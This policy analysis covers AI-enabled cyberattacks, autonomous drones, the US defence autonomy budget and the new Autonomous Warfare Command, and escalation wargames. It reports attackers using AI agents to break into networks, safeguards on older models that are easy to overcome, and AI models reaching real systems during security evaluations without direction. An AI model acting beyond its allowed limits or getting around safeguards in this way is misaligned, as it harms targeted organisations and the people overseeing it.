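Attackers adopted ARTEX, an open-source AI program, within weeks of its release in July 2026. The program automates the work of specialists whom companies hire to attack their networks, so that they can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90 percent of them first appeared after the removal. Researchers and legitimate testers run some of the panels, so the count does not measure the number of attackers.

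Two campaigns give a better idea of the scale. Microsoft said in October that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX after compromising the software supplier ConnectWise. The group's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. In several cases the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. CrowdStrike described a campaign by another China-based group against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents. The attackers planted malware at nine of the organisations.

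Less capable attackers seem to benefit as well. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked for a way in, without explaining how to find one. The agent found and exploited a flaw in 90 minutes. Loui also said that many groups get good results from older, freely available models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. An AI company cannot ban these users the way Anthropic did, because they can run the model on their own machines.

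On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The effects ranged from outages to the compromise of whole systems. Three weeks earlier, when the NCSC launched its annual review, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that AI was uncovering software flaws at a surging rate, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Both statements may be true. Attacks could have risen by less than the number of known flaws, AI-assisted attacks could have replaced some manual ones, or victims could have been slow to report what happened in September.

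The most striking numbers come from Japan, where companies must report breaches of personal information to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives 2,094 reports of unauthorised access from 1 April to 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. Of the 2,094, 830 came in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September, so reports rose from about 10 a day that month to about 52 a day in early October.

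These reports do not show how many of the intrusions involved AI. Nippon.com says only that many are thought to have. One attack on a cloud provider can produce reports from many customers, so the number of separate attacks may have grown much less than the number of reports. But the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the total is probably too low. Nobody can say how much of the increase was due to AI until investigators establish, for a sample of the cases, whether an agent was involved.

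The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning of 5 December, describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's official term for AI and does not refer to a system smarter than people. The bureau called the attacks "largely automated", though The Hacker News notes that people still chose the targets and oversaw the agents in the campaigns documented so far. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) points out that the bureau did not identify the agencies attacked or the people responsible, and announced no arrests. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies,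 state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but it gave no count and did not separate attempts from break-ins.

Several governments and companies agree that the attacks are real and increasing, but nobody has published a reliable count. The attacks that investigators recognise may not be typical. According to the FBI, traffic and file names from ARTEX may contain the word "artex", which makes that tool easy to identify. Attackers who remove that word, or who use a less conspicuous program, are more likely to be mistaken for human intruders.

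### Faster and cheaper, but not new

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC's finding that the attackers relied entirely on known weaknesses and that their tools let them do nothing they could not have done without them. Standard good practice, such as installing updates promptly, would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks also produced so much traffic that defenders could easily detect them, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

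The rise can still do harm, because many organisations have left old weaknesses in place for years while no attacker had the time to look for them. A forgotten password or an unprotected connection between two programs could go unnoticed when a person had to find it. An agent may find it in minutes, and it costs little to run the same search against thousands of organisations. Hospitals and town councils that used to be too unimportant to attack can therefore face attacks that are new to them, even if experts know the methods well.

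The assessment also describes only the attacks seen up to November. On 1 December the NCSC called a new test result "a significant step up in cyber capability". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that evaluates AI models. The testers had planted no flaw in the simulated network, so the models had to find their own way in. The result does not show that attackers have done the same to a real target.

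### Drones of armed groups and cartels

Armed groups began using drones as weapons well before AI agents existed. In October 2016, a booby-trapped Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. During the battle for Mosul that followed, the group dropped small bombs from commercial quadcopters. Hamas used the same method on 7 October 2023 against the observation towers and remote-controlled guns on Israel's border with Gaza.

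Drug cartels have also started using drones as weapons. Mexico's defence ministry counted about 260 attacks with bomb-carrying drones between January and mid-August 2023, and a year later the army acknowledged that such bombs had killed some of its soldiers. In Colombia, at least 12 police officers died in August 2025 after an armed group attacked their helicopter with a drone.

People flew these drones by remote control. Intelligence Online reported in 2025 that Ukraine's security service was investigating whether cartel members had joined its foreign volunteers to learn to fly FPV drones. If they had, piloting skill was still scarce enough that cartel members would travel to a war to learn it.

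Other groups have used drones that need no pilot. In January 2018, 13 small drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria, the Khmeimim airfield and the naval facility at Tartus. Russia's defence ministry said they had flown to pre-programmed satellite-navigation coordinates. Many of the long-range drones that the Houthis in Yemen have launched work similarly. Like the basic Shahed, these drones do not select their own targets. In the disputed Libyan case of 2020, the UN panel attributed the use of the Kargu-2 to forces of the internationally recognised government, which had Turkish support, so that case is not an example of a non-state group using a weapon that selects its own targets.

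None of these attacks involved the kind of autonomy that Ukrainian experts believe they found in the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia. That may be partly because investigators rarely get to examine the software of a cartel's drone, which makes such autonomy hard to verify.

### Which barriers autonomy lowers

Autonomy would help a small group most by reducing the number of trained people it needs. By estimates from Ukraine, a beginner needs at least three months to learn to fly an FPV drone, and one strike takes a crew of three to six. Ten simultaneous strikes would therefore need 30 to 60 people, more than many armed cells have. With terminal guidance, a mediocre pilot can hit a moving vehicle, and a drone that chose its own target would need no pilot.

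Drones that choose their own targets would also reduce the group's dependence on radio. Police and soldiers can jam a control link or trace its signal back to the pilot. Without a link they can do neither, and the team can leave before its drones reach the target. But the attack on Khmeimim shows that a group can already get these advantages against a building or an airfield by entering coordinates. Letting a drone choose its target helps only when the target moves or its exact location is unknown.

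The necessary computers and software are not hard to get. The module from the Zaporizhzhia drones is cheap, anyone can download open-source autopilots and image-recognition programs, and consumer drones have been able to follow a person or a car for years. An armed group may also accept poorer software than an army would, because a group that wants to terrorise a town does not mind hitting the wrong car. Armed forces that try to obey international humanitarian law have to keep misidentifications rare.

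Groups that build their own autonomous drones face other barriers. A drone does little damage without explosives that go off at the right moment, and obtaining and handling them is dangerous and attracts police attention. The group also needs information about the target. Recognition software can pick out a truck, but someone has to know which road the convoy will take and on which day. Telling a particular official's car from similar ones requires far more than a general image library. Somebody also has to replace batteries, repair damaged airframes and test each drone before use. Groups with a state sponsor can avoid much of this work by receiving finished weapons, so they are likely to get autonomous drones sooner.

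### Who gains more in cyberspace

Someone who breaks into computer networks needs no explosives and can attack a thousand organisations from one room. Autonomy therefore cuts a larger share of the attacker's costs online than in drone attacks. But defenders can use the same AI models, and specialists disagree about which side benefits more.

Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that AI helps attackers more than defenders, at least for now. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, summarises the argument. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, because a break-in either works or fails, and it can easily try again. A defender's agent gets no such signal, because an absence of intruders may mean that the defence worked or that nobody attacked. The defender's agent also acts on live systems, where a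 faulty update or a badly chosen blocking rule can shut down the business it is supposed to protect, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. The risk of an agent going wrong was already real when Chismon wrote, because AI models had reached real systems during security evaluations that summer with no attacker directing them.

In November the same agency's annual review nevertheless concluded that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own the network, so they can monitor and change it, decide what counts as normal behaviour, and look for flaws before anyone attacks. Martin reports that the British government expanded a pilot project, planned for four weeks, into its live systems, where AI models found hundreds of potential problems, some critical. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Chismon was describing what defenders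 can safely automate now, while the review added that defenders will gain the advantage only with investment and disciplined use.

Organisations are not protected from a known flaw until they install the fix. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned of a "patch wave", in which organisations would have to install many updates quickly as AI exposed old flaws, The Record reported. Such haste may already have caused problems in the United States, where, Johnson writes, widespread patching of AI-discovered flaws appears to have been partly responsible for outages in autumn 2026, the kind of self-inflicted damage that Chismon described. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does great damage but also clears the undergrowth that feeds such fires.

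The practical disagreement is over how much defenders should let machines do without human approval. The FBI recommends that organisations revoke stolen passwords and isolate affected machines automatically, then have staff review this afterwards, because a person would respond too late. Chismon would keep a person in charge of most such actions. His criteria for automation suggest a compromise, since they include how much an action affects and whether it can be reversed. Locking one user's account for an hour meets these criteria much more easily than changing the rules for a whole company's network.

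The number of victims is the number of organisations attacked multiplied by the share of attacks that succeed. In the CrowdStrike case, the group succeeded against nine of more than 200 targets, a rate below 4.5 percent. If agents let the same group attack ten times as many organisations, defenders would have to cut that rate to below 0.45 percent to keep the number of victims the same.

Monthly figures for attempted break-ins, confirmed break-ins and the damage per break-in would therefore settle the matter. If attempts rose while confirmed break-ins held steady, that would mean defenders were keeping up. Comparing organisations that follow the NCSC's advice with similar ones that do not would also help. If good practice prevents nearly all of these attacks, almost all new victims should come from the second group. Another measure is whether organisations install the fix for a newly published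 flaw before attackers' agents exploit it.

The UK has also committed £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents that will start by detecting and blocking attacks. Data on how often those agents stop intruders and how often they mistakenly block legitimate work would directly test Chismon's objection.

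## Does the evidence show that autonomy is a present security issue and not a speculative one?

Autonomy is a present security issue because armies, spies and criminals already use autonomous systems, which let them attack more targets with fewer people. This use does not justify everything that governments now do about autonomy, because much of the new spending depends on predictions about future wars.

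The argument that autonomy is a present issue has three steps:

1. Autonomous functions are in operational use.
2. These functions change what states can do to one another.
3. Governments must therefore decide about them now.

The word "functions" makes it much easier to prove that autonomy is in use, because it covers both terminal guidance and an AI agent's work inside a network. The claim holds even if the drones at Zaporizhzhia did not choose their own targets. The evidence includes recovered hardware, orders for guidance software and AI companies' records of intrusions.

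Evidence that autonomy changes what states can do includes CSIS figures on the success rates of FPV drones with and without onboard guidance, and reports of how many organisations a hacking group can attack when AI agents do most of the work.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that governments lose something by waiting. A government could agree that autonomy is in use and has effects, and still sensibly wait if it lost nothing by doing so. Official orders, budgets and new commands show that governments have chosen to act, but they do not show that the choice was right.

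### The American order to adopt AI

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. It gave agencies 120 days, until early October, to set up shared exchanges of data and models, submit standard methods for testing AI, and change their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Officials had 90 days to plan secure computing centres and a test range for AI, and the Pentagon had 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09.

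Contracts must prevent companies from disabling or substantially altering an AI system the armed forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The memorandum kept its predecessor's language on human accountability and civil liberties but dropped the requirement for several layers of review before deployment.

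Most of these orders concern AI in general. Apart from the order to revise the directive, the memorandum mentions autonomy only once, in a complaint that competitors deploy "sophisticated autonomous technologies" with little regard for human oversight. The complaint names no country, weapon or incident, and nobody outside government can check it, so it is weak evidence of what rivals have fielded. A later paragraph orders the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI, which intelligence agencies would want however much evidence they already had.

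### A request for $54.6 billion

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) is the Pentagon's main office for autonomous systems. It took over Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, mainly for the Pacific. Its staff test drones with their manufacturers, and also test the software that would coordinate the drones. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) puts the group's budget at $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, about 242 times as much, for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026.

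Only $1 billion of that was in the regular budget. The other 98 percent depended on reconciliation, which lets Congress pass a spending bill by simple majority.

| | Amount for the group | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 budget | $225.9 million | Received |
| Fiscal 2027 request, regular budget | $1 billion | Congress had not settled the budget |
| Fiscal 2027 request, reconciliation | $53.6 billion | No bill passed |
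| House committee's bill for fiscal 2027 | $1 billion | Not law |
| Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 | $3 billion in additional money | Not law |

Congress is unlikely to grant most of the request. *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) reported on 23 November that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, considered Congress "out of time" for reconciliation. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* gives the group the $1 billion in the regular request, more than four times its 2026 budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* adds $3 billion across the services. If that comes on top of the $1 billion, as the wording suggests, the total would be about 18 times the 2026 budget but only 7 percent of the request.

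Some of the shortfall reflects budget procedure more than doubts about autonomy. Defense One (2026) quotes a senior staff member as saying that the House committee responsible for defence policy did not add money to the regular budget in case reconciliation failed. The Congressional Research Service reports that Ken Calvert, who chairs the House's defence spending subcommittee, told Air Force officials in April that he would put priority needs in the base budget or a supplemental bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to paying for lasting programmes with one-time money. It notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress approved them.

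The same senators did move other programmes that the administration had left to reconciliation into the regular budget. The administration had asked for $43.4 billion in one-time money for new multiyear munitions contracts, and the committee included $40.6 billion for such contracts. That was about 93 percent of the munitions request, compared with less than 6 percent of the autonomy group's. The senators may have been more worried about missiles, since they wrote that operations in 2026 had exposed how small US munitions stocks were. They may also have doubted that an office with a budget of $226 million could spend $54 billion well. In either case, they did not treat the autonomy request as equally urgent.

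### Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters for autonomous systems on 30 September 2026. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the US military's twelfth combatant command. Such commands direct forces from several services in one region or for one function, such as cyber operations. This one would also have "service-like authorities", so it could do some of the buying and training that the Army, Navy and Air Force usually do for themselves. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up a component command.

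*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth presented the command as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. In a speech, he said the lesson from Ukraine was that no single type of drone wins wars and that an army needs a system built to adapt. He insisted that "this is no theory" and announced new military job categories for people who will work with autonomous systems. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, has a year to prepare the command.

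*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets out the timetable for the command. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command requires a law. If Congress does not pass one, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

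In June the Senate Armed Services Committee had also approved a bill that would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. Members wanted some centralisation because warfare was changing so quickly, according to a staff member quoted in Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The senators were more cautious than Hegseth about the command's powers. Their version would have limited authority to buy equipment, and they expect the services to eventually take over preparing unmanned forces.

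The executive and a Senate committee separately concluded that the existing organisation was too slow, which is better evidence than a single speech. But the command does not exist yet, so for now it is evidence only of a plan.

### What other governments have done

Other governments' statements also tend to describe intentions. In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, the US intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, and they listed intelligent weapons among the uses of AI it was pursuing. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and in October 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the country would speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. These statements don't show what Chinese forces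 can do today. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so investigators have no wreckage to examine.

Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, and Russia formed a branch with the same name in November 2025. Both governments did this during a war, when they were short of soldiers and money and a bad decision would have led to battlefield losses, so their choices are better evidence of military value than a peacetime plan. However, these choices are evidence for the value of unmanned systems in general, and people still steer most of those.

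The United Kingdom's government promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems alongside its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025. It also committed £1 billion to a "digital targeting web", due in 2027, that would connect sensors and weapons. NATO bought a version of the Maven software in 2025 for its operational headquarters. Of these, NATO's purchase is the clearest evidence that officials need software that already exists, although Maven is only a decision-support system.

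### Is the issue drones, and not autonomy?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that the real change is cheap drones. A pilot with a headset and a few hundred dollars' worth of equipment can destroy a tank without any automated decisions. If drones carry out 80 percent of strike missions in Ukraine and people steer most of them, the sceptic could conclude that drones deserve the attention and autonomy is a minor detail.

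Officials' statements support the sceptic. Autonomous Warfare Command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost more than the weapons used against them. Hegseth named Project Agincourt after a battle that, by his account, the English won with a new, cheap weapon, the longbow. Both are arguments for large numbers of cheap weapons, a need that remotely piloted drones would also meet.

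Budget figures also mix drones with autonomy. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the Pentagon requested $74 billion for drone and counter-drone technology as part of a plan to triple spending on autonomous warfare. An army needs counter-drone defences whether or not the enemy's drones are autonomous. The House committee would give $1.4 billion to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force and $1 billion to the autonomy group.

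If every drone lost its onboard software but kept its pilot, most of the attacks in Ukraine could still happen. However, the CSIS figures suggest that many more would fail in the last kilometre, so a side without terminal guidance would need more drones and pilots to do the same damage.

Terminal guidance therefore has an effect separate from that of the drone carrying it, but it does not make a weapon autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The sceptic is right that nobody has shown that machines choosing targets changed the course of a battle. The few documented cases, including the deaths at Zaporizhzhia, show that machines may have chosen targets, but not that this gave anyone a military advantage.

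The objection does not apply to cyberspace, where drones cannot explain the effects. The new element in the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 was the agent. It used old methods, as the NCSC found, but it changed how many targets the attackers could reach and how long each attack took. A spy service that can target thousands of organisations is a greater threat to a government than one that uses the same methods but has the staff to target only 50.

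Autonomy also matters in older defensive weapons. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode can engage a missile that arrives within seconds, too fast for a ship's crew to aim by hand or by remote control. Navies accepted this decades ago with little controversy. Such weapons make autonomy a present security issue, but they would hardly justify a new command on their own.

### What spending can prove

Another objection is that the official evidence may be unreliable. Governments have paid for many weapons that did not work and prepared for many threats that did not exist. A budget request shows what officials believe, or want others to believe, and contractors have reasons to encourage them. For example, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon is setting up Project Meridian, a study of the future of war. Two of its three co-directors are Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the drone maker Anduril, and Elon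 Musk of SpaceXAI. If the study finds that autonomous weapons will dominate, Anduril could sell more of them.

The objection is correct about the $54.6 billion request, which is almost no evidence of whether autonomous weapons work. The Pentagon asked for the whole sum as research and development money, which pays for capabilities it does not yet have. Breaking Defense quotes Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who works on the Pentagon's budget, as saying the money would go mainly to rapid innovation and new capabilities.

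Spending is better evidence when the buyer gives up something else for it. In June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if reconciliation failed, the department might have to trade expensive conventional weapons for autonomous ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* quotes Michael asking how many "exquisite" systems officials were willing to sacrifice. Cancelling a fighter or a warship to pay for drones would show real confidence in them. But Michael only raised the possibility, and the Senate committee gave priority to missiles when it had to choose.

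Wreckage and intrusion records prove that autonomy is in use, so the argument does not need budgets for that. Spending can still support the claim that autonomy affects relations between states, even when the beliefs behind the spending are mistaken. For example, a false report can start a security dilemma. If one government wrongly concludes that a rival has fielded weapons that choose their own targets, it may buy similar weapons, and the rival may then build its own in response.

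NSPM-11 is therefore more useful as evidence of American fears than of foreign weapons. It cites competitors' autonomous technologies as a reason for the United States to move faster, so at least one government says it is changing policy partly because of what it believes rivals are doing. To show a complete security dilemma, historians would need a rival's internal documents, or a purchase by a rival that followed an American one and had no other likely cause. Russia and Ukraine are poor test cases because they were already fighting, and either would have bought better drones whatever the United States did.

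### Security as a political label

The third objection comes from political theory. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argue that issues become security issues through a political process. Someone with authority presents a problem as a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as a state, and claims the right to break normal rules to deal with it. This "securitising move" succeeds only if the relevant audience, for instance a parliament or the public, accepts it. People then stop debating the issue by comparing costs and alternatives, and treat it as urgent and often secret. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally want to avoid this and would rather return issues to normal politics.

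On this view, asking whether autonomy "is" a security issue overlooks how the label helps officials obtain money and powers that they could not get for a subject called, say, industrial automation. Parts of American policy fit the theory. NSPM-11 orders agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers" to deployment and provides for a classified annex. The Pentagon's memo on the new command includes a way to proceed if Congress passes no law. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American civil liberties group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Small Wars Journal considers NSPM-11's civil liberties commitments unusually clear, but finds no dedicated oversight or reporting to enforce them.

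One reply is that the theory explains how people come to treat something as a threat, not whether the threat is real. If an AI agent steals a ministry's files, the ministry has lost them whether or not anyone calls the theft a security threat. Officials can also exaggerate or ignore a real danger, so the politics and the facts need to be studied separately.

Calling something a security issue also changes less for weapons than for most subjects, because defence ministries already buy missiles and drones under special rules and with a good deal of secrecy. The label matters more for general-purpose AI models, which millions of civilians use. A government that treats these models as security equipment gains a reason to tell private companies what they may refuse to supply, whom they may sell to and what they may publish. NSPM-11's contract rules are a modest step of that kind, limited to systems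 the government itself uses.

Congress has not fully accepted the move either. Its committees offered a small part of the money and questioned how the administration wanted to provide it. The Senate defence policy bill would write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law, with standards for human judgment, prohibited uses and a central record of incidents. By late 2026 lawmakers were still bargaining over cost and oversight in the usual way, so in the theory's terms the securitising move had not fully succeeded.

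The objection is more effective against the word "now" in the argument's conclusion, because deciding now can easily come to mean deciding quickly, in private and with fewer checks. The use of terminal guidance or AI agents does not require this. A parliament can publicly debate this year whether its army may buy drones that choose their own targets, while keeping the technical details secret.

### Which decisions need a forecast

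Some decisions about autonomy cannot wait, because a government that does not make them deliberately makes them by default. When Germany agreed to pay for Ukrainian drones with targeting software, the contract had to allow the software to do certain things and not others. If the buyer does not specify whether the software may choose a target, the manufacturer will decide. A headquarters that uses targeting software needs a rule for how its officers check the recommendations, and a ministry under attack by AI agents needs a rule for what its own agents may shut down. These decisions concern products on sale and attacks under way, so the case for making them now does not depend on predictions.

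The case for spending tens of billions of dollars does depend on predictions. Its supporters have to assume that drones which choose their own targets will become reliable and will work in the Pacific, where distances are much greater than in Ukraine. They also have to assume that enemies will not find a cheap defence, and that rivals will field such drones in large numbers whatever the United States does. Each assumption is plausible, but the war in Ukraine has not fully tested any of them, and the plan becomes less convincing if any one fails.

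Observers could check some of this before a war in the Pacific. The most useful evidence would come from a part of the Ukrainian front where heavy jamming stopped most piloted drones and both sides used drones that chose their own targets. The forecast behind the American request would have its first real support if those drones kept hitting military vehicles about as often as drones with terminal guidance do. If they mostly hit decoys, wrecks and civilian cars, the Senate committee's $3 billion would look too high.

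## Could autonomous systems start a war or make one harder to stop?

Autonomous systems have not started any known war. The fear that they could rests on reasoning about how they would behave in a crisis, with some support from war games and simulations. Analysts distinguish two kinds of unwanted escalation. Accidental escalation begins with something nobody intended, such as a missile launch caused by a software fault. Inadvertent escalation begins with a deliberate act that provokes a much stronger reaction than the government behind it expected. Autonomy could contribute to both through speed, untested interactions, a lower risk of casualties and unclear signals.

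### How the mechanisms work

Machines can react faster than leaders can confer. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes a worry shared by Chinese and American scholars that combat could outpace human control. Some of the Chinese scholars call this a battlefield "singularity", and some of the Americans call it "hyperwar". CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions a similar fear of "flash wars". The term recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices sharply down and back up within an hour. Nobody has the authority to halt two opposing armed forces the way a stock exchange can suspend trading.

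Rival systems also interact in ways that neither side has tested. A navy can test its autonomous boats against copies of themselves and against its best guess at the enemy's, but the enemy's real software is secret and may change with the next update. Two programs can each work as designed and together produce a fight that neither designer foresaw.

Force is easier to choose when it puts fewer people at risk. A government may send a drone where it would not risk a crew, and its rival may shoot at the drone more readily than at a crewed ship. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) describes an emerging consensus among scholars that drones make states more likely to start using force, but disputes that drones make the resulting crises worse.

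Finally, autonomous systems make governments' signals harder to read. In a crisis, governments communicate partly through what their forces do. A captain can show restraint by holding fire, or resolve by steering towards a rival. If software chose the manoeuvre, the other side cannot tell whether it was meant as a signal. The machines may also misread people. RAND, an American research organisation, expects them to be worse than humans at understanding the signals involved in deterrence, especially signals of de-escalation.

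### A clash in 42 seconds

Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) describes a tabletop game in which American and Chinese forces, both with many uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft, confronted each other in the South China Sea. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander at CNAS who convened the game, found that existing rules for avoiding collisions and incidents are poorly suited to uncrewed vessels. Some rules require precautions that an uncrewed boat cannot take, such as posting lookouts, and others cover only crewed craft.

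In a hypothetical clash, two rival patrols, each of four armed uncrewed boats, meet in disputed waters. Both navies have given their boats the same two rules. A boat turns on its fire-control radar, which aims its weapons, when an unidentified vessel comes within 500 metres. The boat may fire without human approval if a vessel within that distance aims such a radar at it.

| Time | The boats | The commanders |
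|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The two leading boats detect each other at 2 kilometres. Each travels at 10 metres a second, so the gap closes at 20. | Duty officers see a routine contact. |
| 75 seconds | The gap reaches 500 metres, and both boats turn on their fire-control radars. | Nothing has changed on their screens. |
| 76 seconds | Each boat detects the other's radar. | An alert appears. |
| 78 seconds | Both boats fire. | The officers open the alert. |
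| 90 seconds | Both leading boats sink. The other six have received warnings over their data links and open fire. | The officers see lost connections, which could mean a collision, a fault or an attack. |
| 2 minutes | Five boats have sunk, and the other three have no missiles left. | The officers telephone their regional commanders. |
| 10 minutes | | Each regional commander has records from one side only. |
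| 30 minutes | | National leaders hear of the clash. |
| 60 minutes | | The two capitals speak for the first time. |

The shooting lasts 42 seconds and ends almost half an hour before any national leader hears of it. Each navy's records accurately show that an enemy boat aimed at one of its own boats and then fired. Neither government can tell whether a person on the other side gave an order. Neither navy's boats would ever have fired first in trials against boats that keep their radars off.

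Shugart argues that the United States should adopt safety rules for uncrewed vessels even if China does not. In this example, a one-sided change prevents a battle only if it covers both the rule on aiming and the rule on firing. If a navy stopped its boats from aiming but still let them fire when an enemy aimed at them, its boats would fire first and it would look like the aggressor. If it also stopped them from firing when aimed at, neither side would fire.

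The clash has destroyed five machines, which does not amount to a war. People will decide what happens next, unless the two sides have linked their boats' alerts to missile batteries elsewhere. The situation would be more dangerous if one of the missiles had hit a crewed ship nearby.

### RAND's game of thinking machines

RAND explored that difference in a wargame with human players, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. All sides had autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, published a move-by-move account of the game in December 2020.

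Early in the game, Japan and the United States held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. On its AI's advice, China then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which bewildered the American players. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine in response, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

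In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the study's lead author, Yuna Wong, recalls that the team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. She said it "was a different game" after the first human deaths.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game. But none of the main steps in the published sequence of moves depended on a reaction within seconds. The sequence is better evidence for two of the other mechanisms. The Americans could not interpret a blockade that a machine had proposed, and China may have seen little risk in destroying uncrewed ships and aircraft. This was also a single game, and other players might have stopped earlier.

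RAND also drew the more general lesson that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. The allies were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one. But the safer arrangement left the allies reacting to China, which largely controlled when the conflict escalated. This could tempt a government to give its machines more autonomy even if it understood the risk.

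### The case that machines calm a crisis

The opposing case starts from the fact that a machine has no family and cannot be taken prisoner. Lin-Greenberg tested whether this affects military advice. Twenty-eight people, mostly military personnel, formed seven teams, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. In otherwise identical scenarios, four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

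None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. They preferred diplomatic protests, threats and shows of force, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a one in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes were exactly the three that had lost crews. In a separate survey, 158 American officers also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

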